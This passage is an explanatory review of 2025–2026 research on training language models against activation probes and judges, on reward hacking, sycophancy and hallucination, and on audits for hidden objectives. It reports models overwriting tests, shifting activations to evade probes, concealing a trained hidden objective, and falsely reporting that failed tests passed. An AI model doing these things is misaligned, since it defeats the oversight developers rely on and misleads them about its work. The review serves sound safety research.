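Every lie contradicted facts in the same conversation, so a careful reader could have caught them all without access to internals. The probe served only to direct an expert's attention. Cundy and Gleave calculate that a detector catching 80 per cent of lies would use 54,600 expert labels on 120,000 replies. Spending those labels on randomly chosen replies would also make lying less rewarding than telling the truth. Lies would then earn an average of 0.64 points by their formula (they report −0.29), compared with −0.4 with the detector. Half the replies in this dataset were lies, and the detector's advantage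 grows when lies are rarer.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes directly in the reward to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a language model invents. The 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 answered questions about subjects such as law and biology, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its claims with a web search. Probes then learned to predict Gemini's labels from the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma.

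Two of the probes find factual claims and estimate whether each is false. When they flag a claim, the policy must maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction addresses the error, and the reward is that estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original Gemma. It kept using the probes after training, to flag claims and to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from fixing or retracting flagged claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, made around 31 per cent fewer false claims, so monitoring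 accounts for much of the complete system's reduction. The policy made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not improve by saying less.

Some of the results suggest that activations hold information that a model's written answers lack. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10 and compared these ratings with the probes' scores. When each method was used to choose from 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma's ratings were not, so the labels may explain part of the gap. Using the probes to score the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

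Prasad and colleagues argue that simple probes should be harder to exploit than ordinary reward models. A large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which reward the wrong thing on new outputs. A probe has far fewer parameters and starts from features the model has already learned, so it can represent fewer wrong rules. This is a good reason to expect a probe to need fewer labels, but a weaker reason to expect it to resist exploitation, because a simple rule can still have large gaps, as Cundy and Gleave's logistic detector did. A direct test would train one policy against a probe and another against a large reward model fitted to the same labels.

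The policy does not seem to have evaded the probes in this experiment. After training, the reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the policy itself, though this check used a single run. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might change the result.

### Comparing probes with judges that read text

A probe is useful in training only if it does better than alternatives such as a language model that reads the output. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three tasks with loopholes and ran each experiment ten times. Unlike Prasad and colleagues, they applied the probe to the policy's current activations.

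In the programming task, the policy could earn full marks by overwriting the tests. Subtracting a penalty whenever the probe or the judge model flagged an output helped little, and most runs still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors that were right only 70 or 90 per cent of the time, with random errors, worked as well as the real monitors or better. A real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so a policy can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random errors. Accuracy measured before training was therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would work during training, as Lyu and colleagues also found with model judges.

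Stronger penalties suppressed more reward hacking but were also more likely to shift the policy's activations away from what the probe could detect. Dropping flagged outputs instead of penalising them prevented that shift, although in some runs the policy still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60 per cent of runs on the easy ones.

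Wong and colleagues used these lessons to redesign the monitors for the other two tasks. In one, the policy answered medical questions from patients who suggested a diagnosis, and it earned partial credit for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. The redesigned probe lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points, and the judge lowered it by 23.2. Both brought the rate down to that of a policy trained without the loophole. In the other task, which rewarded detailed biographies, the policy learned to invent facts. The probe reduced this by only 9 points, and the judge reduced it by 86.2.

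A judge that read only outputs matched the probe on one task and easily beat it on the other. The comparison favours the judges, which were far larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy whose activations the probe read. But it still shows that better judging of outputs can sometimes improve training a great deal, without access to internals.

### Probes that change with the policy

Researchers can also refit a probe as training changes the activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for improving behaviour, passing gradients through their scores, and added a KL penalty to preserve other abilities. With fixed probes, the model's activations quickly moved to the safe side of the probes' boundary, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. Updating the probes after every training step substantially reduced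 harmful compliance. It also made a 14-billion-parameter model more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere.

The study includes one of the closest available comparisons between training on internals and training on outputs. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with probes became less harmful than one trained with DPO on the same set of paired examples, at a similar level of general ability. Training with probes also needed fewer examples, and simple linear probes worked about as well as more flexible ones. However, the probe-trained models often treated harmful requests as harmless ones instead of refusing them. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

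A model that ranks answers may detect that one of them agrees with the user, which is harmless, or may rank it higher for that reason, which is sycophancy. Outputs alone may not show which is happening. To discourage sycophancy, Fel and colleagues measured how much DPO's preference for one answer over another depended on the model's internal signal for agreement, and penalised that dependence. Sycophancy fell in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters without any change to the preference data. Methods that changed only the data or the loss failed in this setting.

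They also revisited the harmfulness experiment and reached a different conclusion about how to build the probe. A fixed direction read from a frozen copy of the model produced equally useful but less harmful policies than continuously updated probes. Both groups agree that a fixed probe is fragile when gradients pass through it into a changing policy. Fel and colleagues, like Prasad and colleagues, work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, so independent replications would be valuable.

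### The auditing game

Developers can also keep internals out of training and read them afterwards to see what training produced. Anthropic tested such an audit in a game in 2025. Its researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit the biases and to hide that it did so. Four teams were asked to find the hidden objective.

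In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and others, 2025), the three teams that had the model's parameters and training data all found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and failed. The result shows that access helps, but not how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it. The replica learned to exploit even the five biases left out of its preference training. Before it was trained in concealment, an automated questioner could get it to describe its objective. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the biases. Two less direct methods also failed on the replica, though they had revealed something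 in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples from the original model. The first had the model write the user's next message, and the second had it complete a description of an assistant's odd behaviour.

The researchers then examined activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One of the 20 most active features was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding a decimal place. It was also active on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had linked them to its own behaviour.

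This finding is less impressive than one from a blind audit would be, because Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers did not repeat the game with teams of auditors, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

### Looking inside the reward model

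Reward models have internals too, and inspecting them could reveal a bias before a policy learns to exploit it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score is a weighted sum of features:

score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Each z is the strength of a feature in an answer, and each w is a weight learned from ordinary comparisons. Suppose an answer has a strength of 2 on a careful-calculation feature with weight 0.3, and a strength of 1 on a flattery feature with weight 0.4. Its score is 1.0, and setting the flattery weight to zero lowers it to 0.6. Answers without the flattery feature keep the same scores.

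Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of control on safety-related features. Changing the features' weights shifted scores on the intended examples and had little effect on others. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions, so a developer would still have to check that a feature labelled "ethical considerations" responds to ethics and not to a pious tone. The shifts in scores also don't show whether a policy trained on the edited scores would behave as the developer intended.

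*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for inspecting existing reward models and reports that two ways of explaining a score give different results. The first calculates how much each component of the network adds to the score. The second replaces a component's output with the one it produced for a different answer and measures how the score changes. On about 695 pairs of answers, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for another, where 1 would mean that they ranked the components identically. The components that appear to contribute most are therefore not a reliable guide to what a developer should change, perhaps because other components compensate. The sum that Zhang and colleagues use avoids this problem at the last step, since nothing comes after it, but it doesn't explain why a feature became active.

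The software also has five modules based on other researchers' theories, including one that looks for several kinds of misbehaviour with a common cause. Nadaf claims credit for the code but not the theories.

A third method needs no access to the original reward model. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a policy's outputs before and after RLHF and trained a new network to give them scores that explain the change. They then split those scores into features. They report that the scores correlate with the true rewards at 0.89 or higher, and that the method detects reward hacking with over 90 per cent precision. The features describe the new network, so the method provides information about the policy only through its outputs. It also requires some known examples of the hacking it is meant to find.

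### Whether to train on internal signals

People who favour training on internals argue that activations contain information that judges need and outputs don't provide. Their case is strongest when the reason for an output matters, as when a model prefers an answer because it flatters the user. In another example, from monitoring, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used stories about everyday tasks in *Breaking Bad* to find a direction in activations that represents a task going badly. In one Qwen model, activity along this direction rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible programming task. The signal was less useful in GPT-OSS-20B because it did not distinguish cheating from honest failure.

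Acting on such a signal can also backfire. Subtracting some of this direction from the Qwen model's activations reduced cheating on one task from 97 to 39 per cent. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 attempts the model then repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

Critics argue that developers should save internals for audits, because training on them may make them unreliable for that purpose. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which defends the practice only under certain conditions, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". The reasoning resembles the case for keeping test questions out of training data. If a policy has trained against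 a probe, a clean reading could mean that the fault has gone or that the probe can no longer detect it.

Training can make a probe fail without removing the information it detected. Suppose false statements produce activations of (1, 0), true ones produce (0, 0), and the probe reads the first number. If training moves false statements to (0, 1), the original probe gives both kinds the same score, but a new probe that reads the second number can separate them. The evidence so far suggests that new probes usually work. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new probes detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well after training as before. Fel and colleagues recovered the probed property with new linear probes in most settings, and their original probes stayed largely reliable if no gradient had passed through the probe scores. They also found cases where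 the information survived only in a form that a linear probe can't read.

These results address part of the critics' objection. A developer can fit a new probe for harmfulness because labelled examples of harmful text are easy to get. But there are no labelled examples of undiscovered faults, and finding those faults is the main purpose of an audit.

Cundy and Gleave recommend, as a compromise, that developers train with one monitor and keep others out of training as a check. But the held-out monitors may not stay independent. When Wong and colleagues trained policies against one judge model, its accuracy on their outputs fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. Those judges read text, so the result might not hold for probes.

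To make their case, supporters need experiments that train two policies from the same labels, one through a probe and the other through a reward model that reads only outputs, and then reliably test both on new tasks. The comparison with DPO on the Mistral model comes close, but it covers only harmful requests to one small model. Supporters also need to show that the gains last when developers train much larger policies for much longer.

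Critics of training on internals need evidence that training on one internal signal damages tools that look for other faults, and that audits with undamaged tools find real problems that output tests miss. Researchers could start by planting the same hidden objective in two copies of a model and training one copy against a probe for an unrelated fault. Auditors could then search both copies for the objective without knowing which one had been trained against the probe.
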